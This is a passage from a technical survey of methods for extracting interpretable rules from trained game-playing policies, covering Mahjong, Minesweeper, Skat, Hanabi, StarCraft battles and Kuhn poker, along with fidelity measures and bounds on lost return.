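The Prolog rules did worse than decision trees in tasks where the input is a few physical measurements, with no objects or relations. In CartPole, the task is to balance a pole, and the teacher scores about 490. The rules were 78.5 points below CART trees and 76.2 below VIPER trees, and scored lower than both in all 15 runs. In Acrobot, they were about 15 points behind. A tree can test a condition once and use the result for every leaf below it, but an ordered list can't share conditions between rules this way. The paper also derives a bound on how much reward the rules can lose compared with the teacher.

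A more basic problem for a game like poker is that the pipeline copies only the teacher's most probable move, which turns a mixed strategy into a fixed one. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, treat nearly equal probabilities as a sign that either move will do, and let the rule learner pick whichever gives simpler rules. This works well in their example of an agent crossing a grid to the top right corner, where going up first is often as good as going right first. In poker, however, the strategy may depend on mixing the moves in those near-equal proportions.

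### Networks built to be read as rules

Another approach is to train a network whose weights can be translated into logic. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) builds one from units that behave like "and" and "or". DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, a set of "and" conditions joined by "or".

Each input x_i is 1 if a condition is true and −1 if it is false. A unit computes

output = tanh(Σ w_i x_i + β), where β = δ (max |w_i| − Σ |w_i|)

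The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 (false) to 1 (true). The unit acts as an "and" when δ is 1 and as an "or" when δ is −1. In a unit with two inputs, both with a weight of 6, β is 6 − 12 = −6 for an "and". If both inputs are true, the sum is 12 − 6 = 6, and tanh(6) is almost exactly 1. If only one is true, the sum is 0 − 6 = −6, which gives false. For an "or", β is +6, so one true input is enough. A weight of −6 would negate an input, and a weight of 0 would make the unit ignore it.

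During training, the weights can take any value, and δ moves gradually to full strength so that the network can still learn. After training, Baugh and colleagues remove connections that make little difference, round the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6, prune again and write out the rules. For a mixed strategy, they round only the weights of the "and" units and keep the network's probability for each move. The resulting rules have the form "under these conditions, go left with probability 0.58 and right with probability 0.42".

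Rounding can change what the network does. In one case, an "or" unit had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33, and rounding made the three inputs equally important, so the rules selected two moves at once. Rounding also lowered the win rate in Blackjack. In a task where the agent walks down a corridor and opens three doors, 26 of 32 training runs succeeded, and 25 of those produced rules that finished in the fewest possible steps. Baugh and colleagues edited these rules by hand to suit a changed goal and converted them back into a network, which completed the new task without retraining.

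These rules describe a network designed to be read as rules. Explaining an existing policy this way requires training such a network to imitate it. Baugh and colleagues did this in a taxi game, where they couldn't get their network to learn from reward alone.

### Fitting a Mahjong program to black-box players

Most of these tasks are small and involve little or no hidden information. *Mxplainer* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied imitation to Official International Mahjong, where an average information set contains about 10^48 situations. Four players each hold 13 hidden tiles and take turns drawing and discarding a tile. The first to complete a valid 14-tile hand worth at least eight points wins. Players earn points by matching some of 80 scoring patterns.

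Li and colleagues wrote a program that plans a hand roughly as they think people do, and left 126 numbers in it adjustable:

- 80 preferences, one for each scoring pattern
- 34 preferences for discarding each type of tile, used to break ties
- 12 weights for estimating the chance of drawing a tile, given that other players may hold copies of it

To choose a discard, the program first searches for up to 64 winning hands that are closest to its current tiles. For each of these target hands, it lists the tiles it still needs and the tiles it could do without. It then gives the target hand a value:

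value = 100 × (sum of the preferences for its patterns) × Π (p_draw + p_claim)

The product runs over the missing tiles. The chance of drawing a tile, p_draw, is its share of all the unseen tiles, adjusted using the 12 weights. The chance of claiming it from another player's discard, p_claim, is the same share multiplied by 3 if the player could claim it from any opponent, by 1 if only from the player on one side, and by 0 if not at all. If 2 of the 100 unseen tiles are the needed tile and the adjustment is 1, p_draw + p_claim is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08 when the player can claim from any opponent, and 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 when the player can claim only from the one neighbour.

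Finally, the program scores each tile in its hand by adding up the values of the target hands that don't need it, then multiplying the total by the preference for discarding that tile. It discards the tile with the highest score.

Everything after the search is simple arithmetic with a fixed number of steps, so Li and colleagues could rewrite this part as an equivalent neural network whose weights are the 126 numbers. They trained the network to predict a player's recorded moves, then copied the numbers back into the program. The method needs only records of play, so it works on people as well as AI systems. They measured how often the player's actual move was among the program's top three choices.

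| Player imitated | Games used | Move among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded program that collects only seven pairs | about 8,000 | 97.15% |
| Strongest Mahjong AI on the platform Botzone | about 50,000 | 93.47% |
| One human player | about 34,000 | 90.12% |

These figures, from the published version of *Mxplainer* (2025), count only situations with a real choice, which are fewer than 30% of all situations. Allowing three guesses is reasonable for discards, because players often throw away several useless tiles in no particular order. It is more generous for decisions about whether to claim a tile, where three guesses may cover all the options.

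An earlier version of the program can be compared with other student models of the Botzone AI. That version applied the 12 weights to claiming tiles instead of drawing them.

| Student | Adjustable numbers | Exact move | Move among the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mxplainer | 126 | 71.95% | 92.75% |
| Mxplainer, enlarged | 3,280 | – | 94.57% |
| Ordinary neural network | 34 million | 75.31% | 95.69% |
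| Decision trees | – | 28.91% | 34.82% |

Mxplainer comes within about three percentage points of a network with 34 million weights on both measures. A random forest of 100 decision trees did far worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the many unfamiliar situations in Mahjong. The DoorKey results suggest that the terms a rule can use may matter as well. Mxplainer starts from a list of promising hands, whereas trees that see only the tiles would have to discover what a promising hand is. Giving the trees the same list would show how much of the gap is due to the tree structure.

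Li and colleagues also checked whether the fitted numbers mean what their labels suggest. For the hand-coded program, the 80 pattern preferences were scaled to add up to 100. The preference for seven pairs was 56, and the next highest was 7. The tile preferences matched the program's fixed discarding order for all but three of the 34 tiles. Next, they took the student of the Botzone AI and multiplied its preference for one pattern, All Types, by ten. The share of its winning hands with that pattern rose from 2.59% to 5.76%, while no other major pattern changed by more than one percentage point. This is evidence that the preferences work as intended in the student, but not that the Botzone AI has anything like them inside.

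### Why discard the nine of bamboo?

Li and colleagues illustrate the explanations with the first discard of a game, when the Botzone AI threw away the nine of bamboo. Its student considered 64 target hands, and they list four of them.

| Target hand | Value | Tiles it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Lesser Honors and Knitted Tiles | 1.000 | 7 of dots, 9 of characters, 6, 8 and 9 of bamboo |
| Knitted Straight | 0.125 | 9 of characters, 9 of bamboo, north wind, red dragon, white dragon |
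| Pure Straight | 0.018 | 2 of dots, 3 and 6 of characters, north wind, red dragon, white dragon |
| Seven Pairs | 0.017 | 6, 8 and 9 of bamboo, north wind, red dragon, white dragon |

The nine of bamboo is useless for three of the four hands, which gives it a total of 1.000 + 0.125 + 0.017 = 1.142. The nine of characters gets 1.125, and each of the three honour tiles (the wind and the two dragons) gets 0.160. With all 64 hands included, the nine of bamboo led by a large margin. The values are useful only for comparing hands, so 1.000 doesn't mean the player is certain to win.

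A Mahjong player can follow this reasoning and disagree with it, which isn't possible when the AI gives only its move. But the calculation is the student's, and the AI could have chosen the same tile for another reason, such as having learned that nines are hard to use. Without the first target hand, the totals for these four favour discarding an honour tile (0.160) over the nine of bamboo (0.142). One could therefore test the explanation by finding positions where that hand is out of reach but the others are not, and checking whether the AI's discard changes as the student's does.

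### The vocabulary decides which rules can be found

A student can represent a policy only through the factors built into it. Mxplainer chooses the discard that least harms its own plans, and it has no term for the danger that a discard will complete an opponent's hand. If the Botzone AI sometimes plays safe, the student must either fit those moves through its preferences for patterns and tiles or predict them wrongly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their program may miss strategies outside its planning scheme, such as long-term deception.

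Imitation can recover a policy exactly when the rule vocabulary can express it. For a simplified game of Blackjack, Li and colleagues used a template in which the player takes another card until the total reaches a threshold. There is a separate threshold for each combination of the dealer's visible card and whether the player has a usable ace. The optimal strategy has this form, and all the fitted thresholds matched it.

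A simple policy can look complicated if the rules' vocabulary lacks the right terms. Suppose a policy pushes left whenever the sum of two measurements exceeds 1. One rule is enough to describe this if the vocabulary includes the sum. Rules that test each measurement separately can only approximate the boundary with a staircase of small boxes. Garrido-Merchán proves that, with B intervals for each of d measurements, the number of boxes along such a slanted boundary grows in proportion to B^(d−1). With ten intervals, there are on the order of ten boxes for two measurements and ten million for eight.

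Baugh and colleagues had a similar problem in the taxi game. A single number encoded the positions of the taxi, the passenger and the destination, so moving the taxi down one row changed it by 100 and moving it across one column changed it by 20. They suggest that short rules were hard to learn because these positions were difficult to separate.

A missing condition can also produce a false rule, such as the one that flags both c and d in Minesweeper. If the vocabulary has no condition for counting hidden cells, a rule learner can't find the exception for a 2 with a fourth hidden neighbour, even if the policy follows it perfectly. Adding the condition "the 2 has exactly one hidden neighbour that the 1 lacks" lets the learner find the correct rule. But the person who added that condition supplied most of the logic, so finding the rule is only weak evidence that the network uses the same logic.

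A network can also learn the conditions that the rules use. In the corridor with doors, Baugh and colleagues put an extra network in front of the logical units to turn the agent's 3×3 view into new true-or-false conditions. These had names such as a_3, and the researchers used a solver to find a short definition of each in terms of the original view. Other definitions may fit equally well.

### Adding history to the rules

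In a hidden-information game, the current view is often not enough to choose the right move. Baugh and colleagues show this with a short corridor where one cell reverses the agent's moves, so that going left takes it right. When the agent could see which cell it was in, the extracted rules were "go left in cell 1; otherwise go right". When it could see only the walls next to it, cells 1 and 2 looked the same, so the rule for both was to go left with probability 0.58 and right with 0.42.

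That rule is accurate for a policy without memory, but a policy with memory could do better. An agent that remembered just leaving the walled cell at the end would know it was in cell 1. Rules fitted to such a policy using only the current view would show a random choice where there was none. In poker, a reader could easily mistake this for a mixed strategy.

The simplest remedy is to add conditions that summarize the past. A policy for Indian rummy might avoid discarding the eight of hearts because the opponent picked up the seven several turns ago. A rule could capture this with two conditions, "the opponent has taken card X" and "card Y would extend a run with X". Mxplainer includes a little of this history: it counts the tiles that haven't yet appeared and tracks how long the game has lasted. But it doesn't record who discarded what, so it can't express that an opponent is collecting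 bamboo tiles.

Alternatively, the rules can have their own memory. A finite-state controller is a set of rules that depend on a current memory state and can change it, such as "in state A, if the opponent takes the seven of hearts, go to state B" and "in state B, keep the eight". Garrido-Merchán notes that earlier researchers have extracted such controllers from recurrent networks. A controller is easiest to read when it needs only a few states. If it needed a separate state for every combination of cards the opponent might have taken, it would be too large to read.

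A third possibility is to use beliefs as conditions, as in "if the opponent probably holds the seven of hearts, keep the eight". These rules are short, but something has to calculate the probability. If a probe does this, it may make inferences that the policy never made.

If the teacher has memory, DAgger also has to run it through the student's whole game up to the position being labeled, because the teacher's move depends on everything it has observed. Showing it only the latest position would produce the wrong labels.

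Extra conditions can also test what information a policy uses. Li and colleagues suggest adding the history of other players' actions to Mxplainer. One could fit the program to the Botzone AI with and without a count of the suits each opponent has discarded, then compare the two versions' predictions on new games. If the count clearly improved the predictions, that would be evidence that the AI uses its opponents' discards. If it didn't, the AI might still use them in a way a simple count can't express.

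## Can the policy's deductions about hidden information be extracted as rules?

Rules fitted to a policy's recorded decisions predict its moves. In Minesweeper, such a rule is close to a deduction about hidden information, because flagging a cell amounts to claiming that it contains a mine. In a card game, a move may not show what the policy has deduced. For example, a policy that always keeps its ten of hearts may have inferred that an opponent holds the ace, or it may keep tens regardless of what its opponents hold.

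A deductive rule has a condition on what the player has observed and a conclusion about what is hidden. The rule is valid if its conclusion holds in every hidden situation that is consistent with the observation under the rules of the game. If H(o) is the set of hidden situations consistent with observation o, the rule "if A, then B" is valid when

B is true in every h in H(o), for every o that satisfies A.

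A single counterexample refutes a rule, and in a small game a computer can search for one by listing every possibility. A 4×4 Minesweeper board with two mines has only 120 possible mine layouts, so checking a rule against every layout in each of the board's roughly 175,000 states takes at most 21 million steps.

The rule "a hidden cell that touches the 2 but not the 1 is a mine", for example, is invalid because it fails when the 2 has a fourth hidden neighbour, d. In that case, four of the 16 ways to place mines in the hidden cells fit the clues, and c is a mine in only two of them.

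### Valid rules and used rules

Whether a rule is valid depends only on the game, so checking its validity can't show whether a policy uses it. Three imaginary Minesweeper policies illustrate why both questions matter.

One policy flags c in the "1–2" pattern, opens c when the 2 becomes a 1, and leaves c and d alone when both are hidden. This is good evidence that it uses the subtraction rule or an equivalent.

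A second policy does not use a valid rule. Suppose one mine is left to find, a revealed 1 touches hidden cells a and b, and the three neighbors of a hidden corner cell e are all flagged mines. The last mine must be at a or b, so e is safe. If the policy opens a, with an even chance of losing, it is not using the number of remaining mines. A program that searched the game for valid rules would still list the rule that shows e is safe.

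The last policy uses the invalid rule, so it flags both c and d on boards with the extra cell. Training may never correct this behavior if such boards are rare. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the policy would want to know about it, but a method that reports only valid rules can't reveal it.

### A complete rule base for Skat

Edelkamp (2026), in *Inner-Learning*, shows what a full set of rules about hidden cards looks like. The rules came from a hand-coded Skat engine, so they don't explain anything a network learned.

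Skat has 32 cards. Three players hold ten each, and the other two cards, called the skat, are set aside. One player, the declarer, plays against the other two. Most of the rules conclude that a particular player cannot hold any card in a given set. From each player's point of view, the program keeps a list of the cards excluded from each hand and from the skat.

Players must follow the suit that was led if they can. Suppose someone leads a heart, hearts are not trumps, and a defender plays a club. That defender cannot hold any hearts, except possibly the jack, because jacks count as trumps. If the declarer has seen the skat, every missing heart other than the jack must be in the other defender's hand.

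Some deductions are about numbers of cards. If a player has five cards left, and only three of the unseen cards they could hold are not trumps, they must have at least two trumps. A list of excluded cards can't express this, so Edelkamp added upper and lower limits on how many cards from a group a player holds.

Edelkamp translated the engine's inference code into 122 rules and generated new code from them. In 965 of 1,000 games, the new version got the same result as the original. An audit attributed the differences to three bugs in the original, including one that assigned information to the wrong player's point of view. Matching results are a fairly weak check, since two programs can make different deductions about hidden information and still play the same cards.

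Another 11 rules came from an expert's strategy document, and six more set limits on numbers of cards, which brought the total to 139. Edelkamp compared the versions over 83,844 games.

| Version | Rules | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Original engine | – | 84.65% |
| Extracted rules | 122 | 85.09% |
| With the expert's rules | 133 | 85.13% |
| With limits on numbers of cards | 139 | 85.84% |

The margin of error for each step is 0.34 percentage points, so the expert's rules made no measurable difference. The percentages in the paper's table match its counts for only one of the three player positions, although Edelkamp describes them as games won from all three. By the paper's counts, about 65% of games were won from all three positions, and the full rule set raised that share by only 0.2 points.

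Some of the 139 rules are not valid deductions. One is that a defender who discards a ten on a trick they cannot win does not hold the ace of that suit, because they would have played the more valuable ace first. But the rules of Skat allow the defender to keep the ace. For a defender who sees ten cards at the start, the other 22 could be distributed in roughly 43 million ways, and many of those deals give one player both the ace and the ten.

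Edelkamp nevertheless gives this rule a confidence of 100%, and the program never restores a card it has excluded. If an opponent discards the ten and keeps the ace, the program rules out the true deal for the rest of the game. Self-play is unlikely to reveal this kind of mistake, because all the players play the way the engine does.

A neural network would be much harder to treat this way, because it has no inference code to translate. Any deductions it makes are spread over weights that also choose its moves, so one would first have to find them, for example with a probe. The audit would also be harder. Edelkamp could read the engine's code and judge that a mismatch came from a programming mistake. With a network, a mismatch might come from an error in the extracted rule, an error in the network, or a graded guess by the network where the rule gives a definite answer.

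### Rules over belief states

Beliefs are easier to relate to moves when a program calculates them explicitly. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2020) studied such a planner in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*. The planner keeps a large sample of possible hidden situations and simulates the results of its moves in them. The probability it assigns to a fact is the share of sampled situations in which that fact is true.

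In the XPOMCP method, an expert writes a rule with blanks, such as "open the right door when the probability that the treasure is there is at least __". A solver then fills in the thresholds that make the rule agree with as many of the planner's recorded decisions as possible.

The rule-extraction method was tested on the Tiger problem, in which one door hides a treasure worth 10 points and the other hides a tiger that takes away 100. The player can give up one point to listen for the tiger, but 15% of the reports are wrong. The solver found that the planner listened while neither door had a probability above 0.847 of hiding the treasure, and opened a door when its probability was at least 0.966.

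These odd-looking thresholds have a simple explanation. One report makes a door 85% likely to hide the treasure, and two reports that agree make it

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97.

The thresholds are close to these two values, and the planner's belief never fell between them. The rule therefore amounts to "listen until one door is two reports ahead", which a person could follow without calculating probabilities.

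In another test, a robot had to choose its speed along a path with hidden obstacles. Under the fitted rule, the robot should go at full speed if the current stretch was at least 91% likely to be clear, with two further conditions for less certain cases. Of 3,500 decisions, 33 broke the rule, mostly by a small margin. Four broke it by a large margin, and in one of these the robot went at full speed although it judged the stretch about equally likely to be clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. Mazzi and colleagues had deliberately given the planner a wrong setting and hoped to find such mistakes.

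An expert still has to suggest the template's form. In *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time*, Veronese, Meli and Farinelli (2025) instead used a program that searches for the shortest set of logical rules that fits a planner's beliefs and actions. One test was a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees ghosts and food only within two cells. They wanted rules that would speed up planning, so they fitted them only to games with above-average results. Such rules describe the planner's better games and could leave out its typical mistakes.

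*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applied this type of rule learning to policies trained by reinforcement learning. People still had to choose the terms the rules could use, and each rule's conclusion was again an action.

None of these rules describes how a player forms beliefs from observations. The planners update their beliefs with a model of the game that their designers supplied, so there was no learned inference to extract.

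### Rules fitted to a network's internal features

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, fitted rules to what happens inside a six-layer transformer instead of to its moves. The transformer predicts legal moves in Othello on a 6×6 board. Othello has no hidden information, and the network learned from random games without reward, so the paper tests the method but is not an example of extracting a policy's deductions about hidden information.

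A single activation in a network often helps represent several unrelated facts. To separate them, Zhang trained a transcoder for each layer, a second network that learns to reproduce part of that layer's computation. Each transcoder has 8,192 features, but in the first five layers only about 10 to 30 are active at a time. With a transcoder in place, the Othello network predicted legal moves almost as accurately as before.

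Zhang then fitted a decision tree to each feature to predict when the feature was active, using about 700 yes-or-no descriptions of the board and the previous moves. The score was F1, which is 1 if the tree makes no mistakes; false alarms and misses each lower it.

In the first layer, 58.1% of the features Zhang analysed had a tree with an F1 above 0.99. The share fell to 16.7% in the second layer and 1.8% in the sixth (Zhang's layer 5). Many early features have simple rules. For example, one is active until someone plays on either of two squares near the centre. The later layers have to compute which moves are legal by checking lines of pieces in several directions, which short rules rarely capture.

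More powerful models didn't help much. For 13% of the transcoder features, neither a single tree nor 100 trees combined reached an F1 of 0.9. Zhang concluded that the main obstacle was missing descriptions of the board, much like the missing conditions that limit rules fitted to moves.

Zhang also tested whether the network uses some of these features. At a point in one game where the last move was on square 32, Zhang swapped the activations of the features for "the last move was on 32" and "the last move was on 18". The probability of moves that would be legal only after a move on 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%, while the probability of moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. Five other interventions also had large effects, but all six were in a single game.

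The same steps could test for a deduction in a network that plays Skat. Suppose a feature becomes active exactly when an opponent fails to follow a heart lead. The tree would recover the condition of Edelkamp's rule but not its conclusion, because the feature might only record that the opponent played a club. If switching the feature on made the policy play as though that opponent had no hearts, that would be evidence that the policy draws the conclusion and acts on it.

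### A rulebook the agent writes itself

If an agent writes down its own rules, researchers don't have to search its activations for them. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) built such an agent from a small language model and had it learn Minesweeper on a 5×5 board with three mines, without telling it the rules. The agent regularly reviewed its games and rewrote a rulebook and a list of strategies, which it read before each move. The researchers also trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning.

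The agent eventually won 54% of its games, compared with 26% for a model that had the true rules but no training. A version of the agent that never wrote rules hardly improved during training. This is better evidence of the rulebook's effect than the comparison with the untrained model, which doesn't isolate it.

Some rules in the agent's rulebook are valid, such as the rule that if a number has exactly that many hidden neighbours, they are all mines. But the agent also wrote that a won board has no hidden cells left, which is wrong because the three mines stay hidden. In one recorded decision, it correctly reasoned that a board with only mines hidden is a win. The rule and the decision may come from different stages of training, but the example shows that an agent need not follow the rules it writes.

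These rules are given to the agent rather than extracted from it, so they are easy to test. A researcher can delete or change a single line and see whether the agent's moves change. If they don't, the agent may have learned the same rule in its weights, or it may never have used that line.

### Where deduction ends in Hanabi

In Hanabi, much of what a player infers from a hint depends on conventions between partners and doesn't follow from the rules of the game. In an example from *Off-Belief Learning*, a partner reveals that a card is green. The player then knows that the card is green and, if the two have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, also knows that it is playable. But the hint is also consistent with deals in which the green card is unplayable, so "a card hinted as green is playable" is not a valid deductive rule.

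A rule that relies on an agreement between partners becomes valid if the agreement is added as a premise. When the partner is a program, one can check such a rule by listing the possible deals, running the partner's policy on each, and discarding those in which it would have acted differently.

Take the earlier example of a card with eight equally likely identities, three of them playable. On literal information, playing the card fails with probability 5/8. If the partner would give the latest hint only for a playable card, the five unplayable identities drop out, and the play is certain to succeed. If the partner would always give the hint for a playable card but also give it one time in five for an unplayable one, the probability of failure is

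(5 × 1/5) / (3 + 5 × 1/5) = 1/4.

The same hint can therefore support a certain conclusion or only a good guess, depending on the partner. Fukushima and colleagues assume a fair shuffle and a player who uses only the record of the game. They prove that a hint adds nothing beyond its literal content if the hidden cards affect the partner's choices only through what those choices literally reveal. The odds calculated from that content are then exactly right.

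Off-belief learning trains agents whose assumptions about their partner are known. A level-1 agent interprets every past action as if a random player had chosen it. During training, the program replaces the agent's real hand with one that fits the literal information, then simulates what would follow from the agent's next move. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had chosen them, and so on.

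Level-1 agents score 20.92 points out of 25 when they play with copies of themselves, compared with 24.10 for level-4 agents. They know the exact colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they play. Judged only on literal information, their plays would fail 7.8% of the time on average, compared with 24.1% for level-5 agents. Many of the level-1 agents' plays could therefore rest on valid deductions. A rule extracted from a level-2 agent might be valid only if it includes the premise that the agent's partner plays like a level-1 agent.

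Agents from ordinary self-play lack such a premise, and a rule extracted from one may not hold for another. One group averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Level-1 agents from different runs average 20.85 together, almost as much as they score with copies of themselves.

Fukushima and Puphal looked for situations where conventions matter. They sorted plays by context, such as the partner's last action and what the player knew about the card, and measured how much less often the plays failed than expected from literal information alone. The table gives this difference in percentage points.

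| Partner's action just before the play | Level-5 agents | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Colour hint that included the played card | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| Rank hint that included the played card | 11.9 | 20.1 |
| Colour hint about a different card | 13.7 | 61.3 |
| Rank hint about a different card | 10.3 | 41.1 |

The agents and the humans get about the same benefit from a colour hint that includes the card they play. They differ most when they play a card that the hint doesn't include. These plays make up only about 4% of human plays and 0.5% of the agents', but they are the furthest from literal deduction because the hint doesn't directly describe the card played.

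These results show when players are probably using a convention, but not what the hint means. The human players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so one could look up the meaning and compare it with their play. There is no such guide for an agent, so one would have to change which cards the hint includes, keep the rest of the game the same, and see which card the agent plays. The test would also have to cover turns without a hint because, as Bard and colleagues point out, a convention can give meaning to a signal that the partner didn't send.

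## How closely do extracted rules match the policy?

Rules extracted from a policy can be valid, or play well, and still describe that policy poorly. To explain the policy, they need fidelity, meaning a close match to it by some stated measure. Researchers use several measures, and the same rules can score well on one and badly on another.

### What counts as a match?

The usual measure is agreement, the share of positions in which the student (the rules) and the teacher (the trained policy) choose the same move. The result depends on whether the positions come from the teacher's games or the student's. Agreement in the teacher's games shows how well the student predicts the teacher's normal play, while agreement in the student's own games shows whether it still chooses the teacher's moves after its mistakes lead to unfamiliar positions. The LunarLander rules fitted without DAgger improved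 their agreement in the teacher's games but still crashed the lander.

High agreement can also be trivial. *ReShap* (2026) compares three kinds of simple student model with policies from three training algorithms, and reports agreement separately from reward. One comparison is missing for the Atari games Ms Pacman and Road Runner because the policy from one algorithm always chose the same action in the recorded games. A rule that always chose that action would agree perfectly and explain almost nothing. Any agreement figure needs a baseline, such as the agreement from always choosing the policy's most common action.

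Another measure is the difference in return, the expected total reward, between the extracted rules and the policy. It shows whether the rules could replace the policy, but the two can reach the same average return by playing differently.

If the teacher plays a mixed strategy, one should also compare the probabilities of its actions. A common way is to add up the differences over all actions and halve the total:

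mismatch(s) = ½ Σ |π_T(a|s) − π_S(a|s)|

Here π_T(a|s) and π_S(a|s) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student choose action a in situation s. The mismatch is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the teacher and the student never choose the same action. If the teacher bluffs one time in three and the student never bluffs, the mismatch is 1/3. Exact matches are rare for actions that can take any value, such as the force of a motor. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) instead uses the average squared difference between the teacher's force and the student's.

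Exploitability is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent can win against the student. The value of the game is what that opponent would win if both sides played perfectly. Exploitability doesn't measure how closely the student resembles the teacher, because it is defined without reference to the teacher, but it can still reveal a mismatch that the other measures miss.

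### Similar agreement, very different results

Agreement and results can come apart completely. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, fitted students to policies for small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. They argued that existing methods such as VIPER favour students that earn high rewards, whether or not those students behave like the teacher. Their own method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the student's return:

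adjusted return = U − η (π_T(a|s) − π_S(a|s))²

U is the return from the current situation onwards, and η sets the weight given to fidelity. After each round of fitting, FIPE keeps the new student only if it has a higher adjusted return. The table gives results for battles with three or eight marines on each side.

| Student | Agreement, 3 marines | Games won, 3 marines | Agreement, 8 marines | Games won, 8 marines |
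|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The penalty made the trees agree with the teacher much more often in the smaller battle, but it made little difference in the larger one. The VIPER tree and the support vector machine both agreed with the teacher about 77% of the time, yet the tree won almost no games and the support vector machine won nearly four in five. The tree's disagreements with the teacher were evidently much more harmful.

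The two strongest students in the larger battle are also the hardest to read, because neither gives a person a short set of rules. The nearest-neighbour student looks up the most similar recorded positions, and the support vector machine weighs many recorded positions against each other.

### How much can a disagreement cost?

Garrido-Merchán proves a limit on how much return a student can lose by disagreeing with its teacher:

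J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 2 · Rmax · ε / (1 − γ)²

The symbols have the following meanings:

- J is the return, with a reward t steps in the future multiplied by γ^t.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value.
- Rmax is the largest possible size of a single reward, whether positive or negative.
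- ε is the disagreement rate, the share of the teacher's time in situations where the student would choose a different move. Later steps count less here too.

The teacher in this formula always plays its likeliest action, even if the trained policy chooses at random.

The factor 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter, appears twice because one wrong move can reduce the return by up to 2 · Rmax / (1 − γ), by turning the best possible future into the worst, and the student can make another at any later step.

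This is so pessimistic that the limit is often useless. Suppose Rmax is 1, γ is 0.99 and the student disagrees 5% of the time. The formula allows a loss of

2 × 1 × 0.05 / 0.01² = 1,000.

But the best possible return is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 and the worst is −100, so any two players' returns differ by at most 200. The formula gives a tighter limit than this only when ε is smaller than 1 − γ, which here means less than 1% disagreement.

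A tighter calculation starts from an exact equation, the performance-difference identity:

J(teacher) − J(student) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) A(s)

The sum runs over the situations where the teacher and the student disagree. d(s) is the share of its time the teacher spends in situation s. A(s) is the advantage of the teacher's move, which is how much better the student would do if it made that move once and then went back to its own rules. The advantage is zero where the two agree, so the sum leaves those situations out.

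The loss from a disagreement therefore depends on how much better the teacher's move is. If the teacher spends 5% of its time in situations where its move is better by 0.002, the student loses 100 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.01. If the move is better by 0.5, the student loses 2.5.

Garrido-Merchán's certificate replaces each advantage in the identity with its absolute value, so that gains and losses can't cancel out. He tested it on the two-room puzzle with a key and a door, which is small enough to calculate every term exactly. Each figure is the average of the middle half of 15 runs.

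| Teacher and rules | Disagreement | Worst-case limit | Certificate | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained teacher | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Partly trained teacher, rules before editing | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
| Partly trained teacher, rules after editing | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

For the fully trained teachers, the certificate was tighter than the worst-case limit by a median factor of about 13,700. Wherever the student and teacher disagreed, the student's move was at least as good, so the certificate equalled the actual difference of 0.073 in the student's favour.

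The certificate is less useful for predicting a loss than this comparison suggests, because calculating it requires a complete model of the task and the student's expected return in every situation. With that information, one can calculate both returns directly. The certificate's individual terms do provide a list of the disagreements that matter, which a person could then examine.

Copying only the teacher's most likely action can also change its behavior considerably, even without an opponent. In a puzzle where the best possible return is 0.81, the edited rules for partly trained teachers outscored teachers that always took their most likely action by 0.57 on average, but outscored the original teachers, which sampled from their action probabilities, by only 0.10. Always taking the most likely action had therefore lowered the teachers' return by about 0.47.

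### When the opponent adapts

The limit and the certificate both assume that the player sees the full state and that the environment stays the same. A card game meets these conditions if we treat each information set as a state and the opponent never changes strategy. The opponent's choices are then part of the environment, like the shuffle. If the opponent studies the student and changes strategy, the environment changes and the old values of d(s) and A(s) no longer apply.

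Kuhn poker is small enough to show what goes wrong in rule extraction. Suppose the teacher is the second player and plays its equilibrium strategy. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. With a king, the teacher always bets after a check and calls a bet. With a queen, it always checks after a check, and it calls a bet one time in three. With a jack, it bluffs after a check one time in three, and it always folds to a bet.

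A student that copies only the likeliest actions never bluffs with a jack and never calls with a queen. Its moves match the teacher's likeliest move in all six information sets. A first player who knows this can do the following:

- With a jack, bet. A queen folds, which wins one chip, and a king calls, which loses two. The average is −1/2. Checking would lose one chip either way.
- With a queen, check, then fold to a bet. A jack checks and loses the showdown, which wins one chip, and a king bets, which costs one. The average is 0.
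- With a king, bet. The student folds both a jack and a queen, so the first player wins one chip.

The table compares these results with the best that the first player can do against the teacher.

| First player's card | Best result against the student | Best result against the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/2 | −1 |
| Queen | 0 | −1/3 |
| King | 1 | 7/6 |
| Average | 1/6 | −1/18 |

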